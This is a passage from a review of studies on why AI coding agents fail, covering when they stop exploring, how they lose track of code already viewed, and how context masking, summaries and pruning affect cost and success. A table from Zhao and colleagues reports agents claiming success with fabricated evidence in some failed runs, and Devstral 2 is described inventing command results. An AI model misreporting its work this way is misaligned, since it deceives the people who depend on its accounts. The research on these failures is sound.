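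An agent also can't locate every fix by looking up functions. *SWE-Adept* (2026) scores function-level localization on only 274 of the 300 Lite tasks, because in the other 26 the reference patch doesn't change any existing function. In those tasks the agent has to decide where new code belongs, and a search for existing functions can only find the surrounding code.

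## Stopping exploration too early or too late

An agent that has found a likely place for the fix still has to decide whether it has seen enough to write it. After every observation, it can search or read further, or start editing. At the end, it can submit or check once more.

If an agent stops exploring too early, its patch rests on an unchecked assumption about the code or the task, such as "the loader will call this method". If the assumption is false, the edits that depend on it may be wrong, and the agent may not find out before it submits. The harm from stopping too late is more predictable. Each extra read uses up a step and some money, and adds text to the context that may crowd out code the agent has already viewed.

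It isn't always obvious from a log when an agent stopped exploring. Liu and colleagues count an editing command as patching only when it changes the application, not when it writes a script to reproduce the bug or a test for the finished patch. An agent that creates a file at its first step may therefore still be exploring.

### False premises in command-line runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked for the step at which failed runs went wrong. They analyzed 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as configuring a Git repository or setting file permissions. The runs used seven models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) in three scaffolds, and 1,184 of them failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels. Their agreement was high, with kappa between 0.78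 and 0.94.

Three points were marked in each failed run: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the outcome; lock-in, after which the agent made no successful correction; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median position was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, but a fifth of the failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

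In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, the agent tried to change into the repository's directory. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed from the empty output that it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong directory and discovered the mistake at step 23, when Git reported no repository there. Printing the current directory at step 3 would have revealed the problem.

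| Cause of the decisive error | What happened | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acted on an assumption it had not verified | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the subject or the tool | 24.0% |
| Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
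| Environment blocker | Something outside its control stopped it | 8.8% |
| Output misreading | It misinterpreted a result or an error message | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal | It continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Premature action | It acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

The share of early stopping depends on which failure categories are included. The closest match, premature action, covers only about 44 runs. Adding false premises raises the share to 34.4%. The wider count seems more reasonable, because an agent that acts on an unverified assumption has also skipped a check. However, many of these assumptions were about directories, permissions or installed programs, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent fixing a bug starts editing too soon.

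The timing suggests that early checks take few steps compared with those they could save. By the medians, a failed run continues for about 20 steps after its decisive error. A one-step check would save as many steps as it uses if it prevented such an error once in 20 tries, even without counting the value of a completed task. The agent would still have to know what to check, and in the Git example nothing looked wrong.

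### Faulty claims behind incorrect patches

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) examines beliefs that agents leave unchecked when working in a repository. The study ran mini-swe-agent on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. It used open-weight models because the full reasoning of commercial models is usually hidden. A language model extracted every checkable claim about the code or the task from the reasoning, an average of 191 per run. A separate agent then compared each claim with the original repository and the documentation, and refuted 11.2% of them. People reviewed a sample of the refutations and confirmed 86.3%, so at least about 9.6% of all claims were false.

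Only 5.5% of the agents' claims about requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of their claims about existing code and 14.7% of their claims that a particular fix would work. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent can usually take a requirement from the task description, but has to infer the code's behavior from files it has only partly read.

DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to the Redis settings in Flipt and stated that the configuration loader would call it. The loader validates only the top-level sections, so the method never ran and the patch accepted invalid settings. In the forum software NodeBB, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It guessed that the tags were case-sensitive ("Probably exact"). But NodeBB converts every tag to lowercase before storing it, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag `locked` by typing it in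 capitals. In both cases the answer was in the repository, and another search might well have found it.

Some agents chose a fix before looking at any code. Depending on the model, 30 to 49 of the 100 runs contained a claim about how a fix would work within the first tenth of the run. On a task in the music server Navidrome, Qwen3.6 named the method it would change and described the change at step 1 of 63, before running any commands. It took the idea from the task description. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because SWE-Bench Pro describes the required behavior in detail.

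To find out whether false claims caused failures, Wang and colleagues worked out what each of the 188 incorrect patches needed to pass, then searched the agent's reasoning for a false claim behind the defect. They found 182 such claims across 127 runs (67.6%). For each claim, they replayed the run to just before submission, corrected the claim in a message, and let the agent revise its patch. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), but only 21 replays resolved the task. Some patches had other defects, and in other cases the tests didn't cover the behavior the agent had fixed.

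This is good evidence that the patches depended on these claims, but weaker evidence that the agents should have explored for longer, because the message gave them the answer and they didn't have to find it. A replay with a neutral request to check the patch again would show how much of the effect comes from rechecking alone.

False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the resolved runs. Often the agent corrected them later, or the patch didn't depend on them. For instance, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then dropped the assumption when its own check failed. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 led directly to a defect. Agents made 191 claims per run but took 70 steps, so they could not have verified each claim with its own command. They would have to pick out the few claims that the patch depends on and verify those.

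Of the 182 harmful claims, 69 were about how the code behaved, 61 about what the task required, and 50 about whether a fix would work. Only two were about where the existing code fell short, the type closest to localization. When these agents stopped too early, they had usually misunderstood the code or the task rather than chosen the wrong place to edit.

### Reasoning instead of looking

An agent may also stop looking because the model reasons about what a command would show instead of running it. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this with 19 models in OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified. The title might suggest agents that explore for too long, but the paper uses "overthinking" for relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be gathering results. It takes three forms:

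- In analysis paralysis, the agent writes long plans but carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, it issues several dependent commands in one step without waiting for the results.
- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because of what it predicts, without testing the prediction.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 3,908 runs from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told which had succeeded. Models trained for extended reasoning averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2. Each extra point corresponded to a drop in the share of tasks resolved of about 8 percentage points among the reasoning models and about 16 among the others. But these figures compare different models, and a weak model may both overthink and write bad code.

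Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative. OpenAI's o1 had a lower average overthinking score at high reasoning effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77). At low effort, it resolved 21.0% of tasks. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each task and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it resolved 27.3%. Picking one of the two runs at random should give about 21%, so the score helped identify the better run. This doesn't show that overthinking caused the worse run to fail, since a run that is already going badly may also receive a higher score.

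The interface had a larger effect. With native function calling, a model issues commands in a structured format it was trained to use, instead of as ordinary text. Function calling raised o1's success rate at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7% and lowered its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling alone explains such a large gain, because it raised o1's score on a general test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

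### How much exploration is too much

The 2024 results for SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo are an early sign of late stopping. Resolved runs had a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21, while unresolved runs had a mean of 21 steps and cost $2.52. A few very long runs raise a mean much more than a median, so the real gap is probably smaller. The agent submitted before its budget ran out in 93.0% of resolved runs and 69.0% of all runs. If both percentages refer to the full benchmark, about a third of the unresolved runs reached the limit. These totals don't separate the budget spent on exploration from the budget spent on failed edits.

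Kim and colleagues measured exploration by comparing what agents viewed with what the reference patch changes. They conclude that agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files and 17 to 25 times more functions than necessary. These ratios are the inverse of average precision, which also falls when an agent misses the right file, so they don't measure only excess reading. The file counts give a lower ratio of about six, since agents viewed between 7.8 and 9.5 files per task on SWE-bench Verified and the reference patches change 1.4 files on average.

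Even six times may not be excessive. When Kim and colleagues added the callers and callees of the changed functions to their reference, it became 11.7 times larger, and many more failed runs counted as Search failures. By that standard, the same agents often explored too little. The function counts are even harder to interpret, because an agent that prints a whole file sees every function in it, needed or not.

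Runs in which the agent never edits the right file are a clearer sign of trouble. Kim and colleagues inspected ten such runs and found what they call code paralysis in four. In those four, the agent viewed the right file three to five times, wrote only scripts to reproduce the bug, and submitted an empty or unrelated patch. Runs that reached the right file without trying to edit it made up only 1.8% of the Edit-Quality failures on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6% on PolyBench, so this extreme form of late stopping is rare.

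### Whether long runs cause failure

It is tempting to conclude from the SWE-agent figures that a long search causes failure. But task difficulty may account for both, as with search loops, and an agent that has already failed may continue for many more steps. Zhao and colleagues recorded what agents mainly did after lock-in:

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
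|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The agent therefore took many of the steps in these runs after it had made the mistake that decided the outcome. The extra steps wasted money but didn't cause the failure. In 71% of successful runs, the agent also made at least one error and recovered from it, taking a median of five steps to recover.

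*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested the link between run length and failure on 9,374 runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The runs came from 19 agents, each a combination of a scaffold and one or more models. Nearly all the agents had attempted all 500 tasks, which let the researchers compare the same runs in two ways.

Each of the 19 agents had longer failed runs than resolved runs, by 14.0% to 111.9%. However, every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could resolve, and the failed runs included more of these hard tasks.

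They then compared resolved and failed runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents resolved and others didn't. Here the result was reversed. Resolved runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the resolved runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%).

An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how both results can be true:

| Task | Strong agent | Weak agent |
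|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 steps, resolved | 20 steps, resolved |
| Medium | 50 steps, resolved | 30 steps, failed |
| Hard | 60 steps, failed | 40 steps, failed |

Both agents took more steps on average when they failed. The strong agent's failed run took 60 steps, while its resolved runs averaged 45. The weak agent's failed runs averaged 35 steps, and its resolved run took 20. But on the medium task, the only one where the agents' outcomes differed, the resolved run took 50 steps and the failed run took 30. In this example, success depends only on the agent and the difficulty of the task, not on the number of steps.

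Mehtiyev and Assunção's second comparison shows that length alone is a poor sign of failure. It doesn't prove that longer runs help, because the agents that resolved a task were often stronger, and stronger agents may simply take more steps. A better test would compare the outcomes of many runs by the same model and scaffold on each task, but the leaderboard data contain only one run per agent and task.

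### When agents make their first edit

The timing of the first edit predicted success better than the length of the run. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with later first edits resolved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across 19 agents. The strongest agents waited until about step 9 to make an edit. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps on edits resolved fewer tasks (−0.78), and those that spent a larger share of the run on validation resolved more (0.50).

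Two agents each took 32 steps on astropy-13579. CodeSweep with Kimi K2 viewed whole files for its first four steps, then tried several patches that failed before finding one that passed a test. SWE-agent with GPT-4 started patching at step 1 and then alternated between edits and runtime errors.

These correlations compare whole agents, however, and don't hold the task or the model fixed. A stronger model may read more before editing and also write better patches, without the reading causing the improvement. Agents also hardly changed their behavior from task to task. For example, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 made its first edit at about step 9.5 whether the reference patch was small or large. With so little variation, the data can't show whether the same agent does better when it waits longer before editing.

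The study may also have misidentified some edits. SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at step 0 on every task, before it could have opened any source file. That edit probably created a new file, perhaps a script to reproduce the bug, which the 2024 version of SWE-agent often wrote first. Mehtiyev and Assunção label such scripts separately, but they assign labels by matching text patterns in the log, and the 2024 `edit` command did not include a file name. The four agents with the lowest success rates all ran in SWE-agent with older models. If the rules counted these agents' scripts as patches, that would inflate the correlations for the first edit and for early editing.

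The link with validation also has a large exception in the scaffold Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which resolved 78.5% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation.

Reading more before an edit doesn't guarantee a better fix. Among tasks whose reference patches change at most ten lines in one file, there were 12 that no agent resolved. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' runs on these tasks and found that the agent had located the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. One task involved a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on high-resolution screens. Each time a user saved and reloaded the figure, the resolution doubled again. The three-line reference patch resets the resolution before saving. In a 61-step run, the agent explored at length and understood the doubling, but it tried to prevent it in the wrong part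 of the program, changing four files in the display code.

### Limits and prescribed workflows

Step and cost limits cap how long an agent can keep exploring. In 2024, SWE-agent's developers suspected that a larger budget would not help much, because most successes came early. The percentages above imply that about 3% of the runs that exhausted their budget were resolved, compared with 17% of the rest. Hard tasks probably explain part of that difference.

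A limit that suited GPT-4 Turbo can be too low for a later model. The two-dollar limit in Deng and colleagues' failure analysis, for example, may have stopped many of Claude Sonnet 4's runs before they reached a fix. The resolved runs in Mehtiyev and Assunção's same-task comparison averaged 44 steps, so a limit of 50 would probably have cut off many of them.

Giving up sooner on impossible tasks would also save relatively little compute. The 55 tasks that no agent resolved made up 11% of the benchmark and used 12.4% of the total compute, so even a perfect rule for skipping them would save only that share.

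Automatic submission recovers some runs that reach the limit. In the 2024 SWE-agent results, it appears to account for about 20 of the 286 resolved tasks, since 7% of the successes came from runs that had used up their budget. It adds almost nothing to the cost of a run, but it can't help an agent that is still exploring and has no edit to submit when the budget runs out. Under a tight limit, there is therefore a case for writing a provisional fix early and improving it later, even though early edits correlate with failure.

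Scaffolds can also prescribe an order of work. OpenHands gives the model 5,602 characters of instructions, including a workflow that puts exploration, analysis and testing before implementation. SWE-agent's instructions take up about 350 characters. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the two scaffolds with the same models:

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | 19.4 points |
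| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.6% | 70.4% | 3.8 points |

They conclude that detailed instructions help weaker models and make little difference to stronger ones. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. The scaffolds also have different tools, and the leaderboard runs are from different times, so the model versions may differ too. SWE-agent's short prompt also has the model explore, reproduce the bug, edit and verify, in that order. The comparison is therefore between a brief workflow and a detailed one, and provides little evidence about whether prescribing an order helps at all.

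A fixed search budget would go further by requiring the agent to start editing after a set number of searches and reads, but none of these studies tested one. Most agents already make their first edit at about the same step on every task, and a fixed budget could make this rigidity worse, so that they read too much on simple tasks and too little on complex ones. A scaffold could instead warn an agent that has stayed in one phase for a long time and let the model decide whether to move on. To measure the effect of either rule, researchers would have to randomly assign different minimum and maximum amounts of reading, keep the model, scaffold and tasks the same, and compare how many tasks the agent resolves.

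## Losing track of code already viewed

An agent can read the right function at step 5, then write a fix at step 30 as if it had never seen that code. The scaffold may have deleted the text to save space or replaced it with a summary that omits a necessary detail. The text may also still be in the context window, but the model fails to use it.

| What happened to the code | What the model still has | What the log may show |
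|---|---|---|
| The scaffold removed the old observation | The command that displayed the code, without the result | The agent opens the same file again |
| A summary replaced the observation | A description of the code in other words | The agent tries to edit a line that isn't in the file |
| The observation stayed in the context | The full text | The patch ignores or duplicates a function the agent has read |

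The signs in the last column don't reliably identify the cause. An agent may reopen a file that is still in its context, or it may guess at code that the scaffold has removed from its context instead of reopening the file. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know what the scaffold sent to the model at each step, which a log of commands and results doesn't always include.

### Reopened files and failed edits

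Two of the anti-patterns that Liu and colleagues defined look like forgetting. In RepeatedView, the agent returns to a file or region it has already viewed. In StrNotFound, an edit fails because the text the agent wanted to replace is not in the file.

RepeatedView includes views that agents repeat for good reasons as well as those they repeat because they forgot the code. An edit shifts the line numbers below it, and the agent may want to check the result. Liu and colleagues write that repeated views often follow failed edits or incomplete localization. In the Devstral-Small run on django-10973, the agent reopened `client.py` after two failed edits, when the file's text was probably still in its context. Hu and colleagues also found agents returning to code they had just printed because `cat` had not given them line numbers.

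Many editing tools require the agent to supply an old passage and a new one, and a StrNotFound error occurs when the old passage doesn't match the file exactly. An agent that rebuilds the passage from a summary will probably get some of it wrong. But a model can also miscopy text that is still in its context, for example by changing the indentation. Liu and colleagues attribute StrNotFound to formatting and small differences in the text, so a count of these errors is weak evidence of forgetting.

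The cause is sometimes clear in single runs. Kim and colleagues describe the edits in the GPT-5 run on django-11848, where the agent had to change how Django interprets two-digit years. It edited the right part of `http.py` at turns 22 and 28. Its edits at turns 34 and 42 failed because they quoted the code as it was before the agent's own earlier changes.

A program could separate such cases from copying errors by comparing the quoted passage with every earlier version of the file. A match would suggest that the agent was relying on an outdated version, and a difference only in spacing would suggest a formatting error.

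### What SWE-agent gained by dropping old observations

The 2024 version of SWE-agent deliberately removed old text from the agent's record. It kept only the last five observations in full, but kept all of the agent's thoughts and commands. Yang and colleagues explain that this preserves the agent's plan and the list of what it has done, leaves room for more steps, and removes old file views that show code the agent has since changed.

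In the ablation with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks, the agent resolved 18.0% (54 tasks) when it kept only the last five observations and 15.0% (45 tasks) when it kept the full history. The gap is about one standard error, so this is weak evidence that dropping observations helps. Part of the gain may also come from the four-dollar limit, because a full history makes every later call more expensive and the budget then covers fewer steps.

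The saving depends on whether the agent needs the text again. Suppose it reads a 100-line window, about 1,000 tokens, at step 5 of a 30-step run. With the full history, the scaffold sends those 1,000 tokens to the model in each of the 25 later steps, or 25,000 tokens. With a five-observation limit, it sends them five times, or 5,000 tokens. If the agent has to reopen the window at step 15, the extra step sends the whole record once more, say 15,000 tokens, and the new copy adds another 5,000 before it is dropped. The total is again 25,000 tokens, and the agent has used an extra step.

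One reread therefore cancels the saving in this example. But agents never need most observations again, especially the output of searches that found nothing, and removing those causes no rereads. The rule's weakness is that it removes observations by age alone, so it removes the function the agent is about to edit as readily as a directory listing.

### Masking and summarizing compared

In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models and compared it with summaries. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a limit of 250 turns. In their preliminary runs, observations (the output of commands) made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so they are the obvious text to cut.

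Their name for SWE-agent's method is observation masking. With a window of $M$ turns, the model at turn $t$ receives the observation from turn $i$ in this form:

$$o_i' = \begin{cases} \text{placeholder} & \text{if } i < t - M \\ o_i & \text{if } i \ge t - M \end{cases}$$

With $M$ set to 10, the code from turn 5 disappears at turn 16. The placeholder shows only how many lines the scaffold left out.

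To summarize, the scaffold waits until 31 turns have accumulated, then uses a second model call to condense the oldest 21 and leaves the last ten whole. Each later summary covers the previous summary and the next 21 turns. A run of 94 turns is summarized at turns 31, 52, 73 and 94, so a default argument that the agent saw at turn 5 has to be preserved through four summaries. Masking removes the code sooner but keeps the agent's own thoughts about it word for word.

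The table gives the share of tasks resolved, with the average cost per task in parentheses. "Thinking" marks runs in which the model reasoned at length before each command.

| Model | Full record | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
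| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

Masking roughly halved the cost for four of the five setups, and it was the cheapest method in four. Summaries saved almost as much, but writing them accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost of a run.

The effect on resolved tasks is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly lowers the share of resolved tasks, but their table marks both drops for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking as significant. With summaries, the drop is nine percentage points, or 45 tasks. Without thinking, the same model did slightly better when the scaffold shortened the record. The results don't explain this difference, so a developer can't assume that a method that is harmless with one model will be harmless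 with another.

If shortening the record forces agents to reread code, runs should get longer. With Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the average run by 13% compared with the full record. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, masking shortened runs from 50 turns to 44, while summaries lengthened them to 52. With Qwen3-Coder, runs with summaries were 15% longer than runs with the full record. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure and so encourages the agent to continue. Rereading code that the summary had condensed would also lengthen a run, and we can't tell from the number of turns which explanation is right.

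The best window size also depends on the scaffold. On 50 tasks in OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a ten-turn window made results much worse, while a 58-turn window did about as well as summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues point out that SWE-agent deletes failed edits from the record and OpenHands keeps them. Ten turns in OpenHands may therefore contain several retries and very little code.

In a version that combines both methods, the scaffold masks old observations from the start and writes a summary only after many more turns, using the unmasked text. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. It also resolved 2.6 percentage points more tasks than keeping the full record, a difference of about one task. With the old settings, in which summaries start after 31 turns, the combination cost more than it saved.

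### Pruning by relevance

Unlike masking, which removes text because it is old, pruning removes lines that a classifier labels irrelevant to the task, and it can do so as soon as a command returns. Pruning suits long files, where an agent may need 30 lines out of 1,000 but need them for the rest of the run.

*SWE-Pruner* (2026) adds a separate classifier that filters what the agent reads from files. One of its case studies is django-10554, a bug fixed by adding a missing deep copy to the `clone` method of Django's query class. Without pruning, the agent accumulated code from loosely related parts of the project and ran out of context space. With pruning, it finished the task and used 83.3% fewer tokens. This task was chosen to illustrate the method's benefit, so the figure shows the potential saving on a favourable task rather than a typical one.

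A separate classifier can also hide a line before the coding model sees it. This is worse than forgetting the line, because the agent would have no reason to look for it. In *SWE-Pruner Pro*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the coding model itself to identify which lines to keep. They found that the model's internal activity while it reads a command's output already indicates which lines are relevant, and they trained a small add-on to turn that activity into a keep-or-remove label for each line.

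Across two open-weight models and four benchmarks, this pruning saved up to 39% of tokens without lowering the quality of the results. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks resolved with MiMo-V2-Flash rose by 3.8%, although it isn't clear whether that means percentage points or a relative change. Even 3.8 points would be only 19 of the 500 tasks. These results are good evidence that pruning saves tokens, but weaker evidence that it helps agents resolve more tasks.

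### Code that agents read but do not use

An agent can overlook code it has already viewed even when its full history is still in context. Lindenbauer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context, even when the context was well within the limit.

*ContextBench* (2026) tries to measure how much relevant code an agent finds and then leaves out. It has 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight languages, and favours hard tasks, with changes spread over several files. Experienced developers spent about 40 minutes per task marking all the code needed for the fix, starting from the reference patch and following its calls, classes and data. GPT-5 then received only the marked code and had five attempts to write a patch. If one passed the tests, a second developer removed any marked code that wasn't needed. If none did, two more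 developers marked the task again from scratch, and all three agreed on a final version.

Based on the published totals, the marked context averages about 460 lines in four files, much more than the reference patch changes. This broader context answers the objection that Kim and colleagues' narrower measure leaves out code the agent had to understand but not edit. The marking was also consistent on 82 tasks with more than one valid patch, where contexts derived from the different patches overlapped by 95% on average.

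*ContextBench* records the code an agent inspects at each step and requires it to list, just before submitting, the code it used for the patch. Let $S$ be the marked code the agent saw at any point, and $F$ the marked code in its final list. The usage drop is

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{|F|}{|S|}$$

If an agent saw 100 of the marked lines and listed 80 of them at the end, the drop is 20%. A second measure, redundancy, is the average share of each new retrieval that the agent had already seen.

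Four models ran in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Retrieval steps | Lines per step | Redundancy | Usage drop | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | 48.7% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | 70.8% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | 55.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | 67.2% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

*ContextBench* attributes the low success rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 partly to their large usage drop. This may be right, but the drop is based on the agent's own list of what it used, and these two models gave the most selective lists. About half the lines they listed were in the marked context (52.9% for Gemini and 48.5% for Devstral), compared with 37.4% for Claude and 30.1% for GPT-5. The drop will be large for a model that lists only a few key passages and small for one that lists everything it opened, regardless of what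 either model used.

Devstral 2 also often wrote out a whole imagined session in one reply, including results it had never received. In one case, the scaffold rejected a reply with 107 commands. Its figures may reflect this mismatch between model and scaffold more than forgetting.

Rereading seems to do little harm by itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reread the most and resolved the most tasks. Agents that read in many small pieces have more chances to reread code, which may be why GPT-5, which read in a few large pieces, had the lowest redundancy figure.

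One of the benchmark's case studies gives clearer evidence of viewed code going unused than the averages do. In django-11138, Django ignored a time zone setting for several kinds of database. OpenHands searched for a function that exists only in the MySQL code and concentrated on that directory, although it had seen the SQLite and Oracle directories in a listing. It couldn't run MySQL, so it reproduced the bug in SQLite, but then fixed it only for MySQL. It had also opened the base class for database operations, but its patch read the setting directly from a dictionary instead of using Django's property for it.

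### Coherence Collapse

An agent can lose its own work as well as code it has read. Kim and colleagues call it Coherence Collapse when an agent reaches the right code and then overwrites its progress or keeps editing without making any. On SWE-bench Verified, they found this in 39.7% of SWE-agent's 914 Edit-Quality failures, where the agent reached the right functions but its patch failed. These runs made up 22.6% of all the SWE-agent failures they analyzed.

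The category covers two kinds of run. In 266 runs (29.1%), the agent edited the right file at least three times but none of the changes survived, a pattern Kim and colleagues call confused thrashing. In the other 97 (10.6%), the agent made an edit close to the reference patch and later overwrote or spoiled it. An edit counts as close if it covers more than half of the lines the patch deletes and more than half of the text the patch adds.

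Kim and colleagues checked the 97 runs more strictly by comparing the agent's best edit in each run with the reference patch, change by change. Five edits were identical to the patch apart from spacing, 25 were nearly identical, 66 matched in part, and one did not match. All five identical edits passed the benchmark's tests when submitted separately, so in those runs the agent had solved the task and then undone its solution.

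Qwen3-32B did this on django-15277, where Django should add a length check to a text field only if the field has a maximum length. At turn 34, the agent made exactly the change in the reference patch. Fourteen turns later, it attempted the same fix again by replacing a larger block of code, and deleted a line that stored another of the field's settings. The submitted patch contained only a script for reproducing the error. Restoring the version from turn 34 would have resolved the task.

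The wider group of 97 includes cases that fit the description less well. On matplotlib-20859, the reference patch changes an import and a check that uses it. GPT-5 got the import right at turn 48 and made a mistake in the check at turn 70. Kim and colleagues count this as a correct edit that a later one corrupted, but both edits are in the final patch. The agent got the second half of the fix wrong but doesn't appear to have lost anything.

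The label "confused thrashing" also covers more than its definition suggests. It depends on how many edits an agent made to the right file and how closely they resemble the reference patch, regardless of whether the agent later undid them. An agent that made three lasting but wrong changes could therefore receive the same label as one that kept undoing its work.

On the other hand, the rule may miss some cases. In the hand check, every disagreement over the broad classes was a run that the second author labelled Coherence Collapse and the rule did not. The overall share ranged from 36% to 56% depending on the rule's thresholds. The pattern was less common with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini (31 to 33% of their Edit-Quality failures) than with Qwen3-32B (48.5%). It also appeared in 32.3% of 455 such failures on PolyBench Verified, ranging from 26.4% in Python to 42.1% in JavaScript, so it isn't limited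 to the SWE-bench projects.

A full context window is a plausible cause, and Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing runs of different lengths. Confused thrashing accounted for 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. This is consistent with a context window effect, but repeated failed edits also make a run longer, and only runs with at least three edits can be labeled as confused thrashing.

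Spoiled edits, by contrast, made up 10 to 11% of the failures in every quarter, and their correlation with run length was 0.001. If the amount of text caused them, they should be more common in long runs. An overfull context therefore can't explain all of Coherence Collapse.

The result still allows for some kinds of forgetting. The median gap between the nearly correct edit and the damage was six steps. A scaffold that keeps only the last five observations would have removed the result of that edit by then, whatever the length of the run. Kim and colleagues instead suggest overconfident refinement, where the agent has not lost track of its work but keeps revising it. Repeating the runs with different limits on old observations would help to decide between the two explanations.

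### Helper agents

Masking, summaries and pruning deal with text already in the agent's record. A helper agent keeps most of the text from a search out of that record. For example, it can search for where the session headers are merged in its own context window and return a short answer, ideally with file paths and line numbers.

Suppose a search takes 12 commands that each return 1,500 tokens, and a helper agent reports the answer in 600 tokens. If the main agent did the search itself, it would carry 18,000 tokens into each later step. Over 20 steps that adds up to 360,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the helper's answer. The helper's own calls also cost money, but it starts with an almost empty record and can use a cheaper model. Masking would save many of the same tokens, since it would remove the search results after a few turns, but the helper's answer can stay in the record for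 the whole run.

The drawback is that the helper chooses what to report before the fix exists, so it may report the function that merges the headers and leave out a caller that depends on the old behavior. When the helper finishes, its context disappears, so a follow-up question may require a new search.

*ContextBench* describes a case in which missing code led to a faulty patch, although Prometheus's search of a code graph, not a helper agent, retrieved the code. In requests-1921, the agent had to stop the Requests library from sending headers that a user had set to `None`. It retrieved two methods of the dictionary class that stores the headers, but not the constructor, and nothing in those methods showed that anything was missing. Its patch then passed the constructor a kind of object it couldn't handle, and 26 tests failed.

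Independent measurements of helpers are less encouraging than the arithmetic. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that the helper design answered fewer questions about code than embedding search did, and that the hand-off between the two agents accounted for about two fifths of its failures.

The repair test in SWE-Explore is closer to bug fixing. Its repair agent saw only the code that another agent had selected, like a main agent that never opens a file itself. It resolved fewer issues with the general agents' selections than with the reference core. This setup is probably near the worst case, because in an ordinary scaffold the main agent can open the files the helper names and read the surrounding code.

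In the same experiment, missing code hurt the repair agent more than irrelevant code did. This suggests that a helper that returns whole functions with their callers is safer than one that returns only the lines it identifies as relevant, although it saves fewer tokens.

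## Which failures come from the tools and which from the model

When an agent misses the function it needed, the file viewer may have cut the function off, or the model may have selected the wrong lines. The log of a single run often fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers have to change either the tools or the model while keeping the other fixed, but most studies of trajectories change both at once.

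Rombaut criticizes Majgaonkar and colleagues and Bouzenia and Pradel for comparing agents that ran on different models. Rombaut also points out that a finding such as "shorter runs succeed more often" could have several causes in the scaffold, which may end runs early, search efficiently, or allow few steps. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) adds that SWE-bench and its successors treat the choice of scaffold as a confound to control for rather than something to study.

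### What a clean comparison needs

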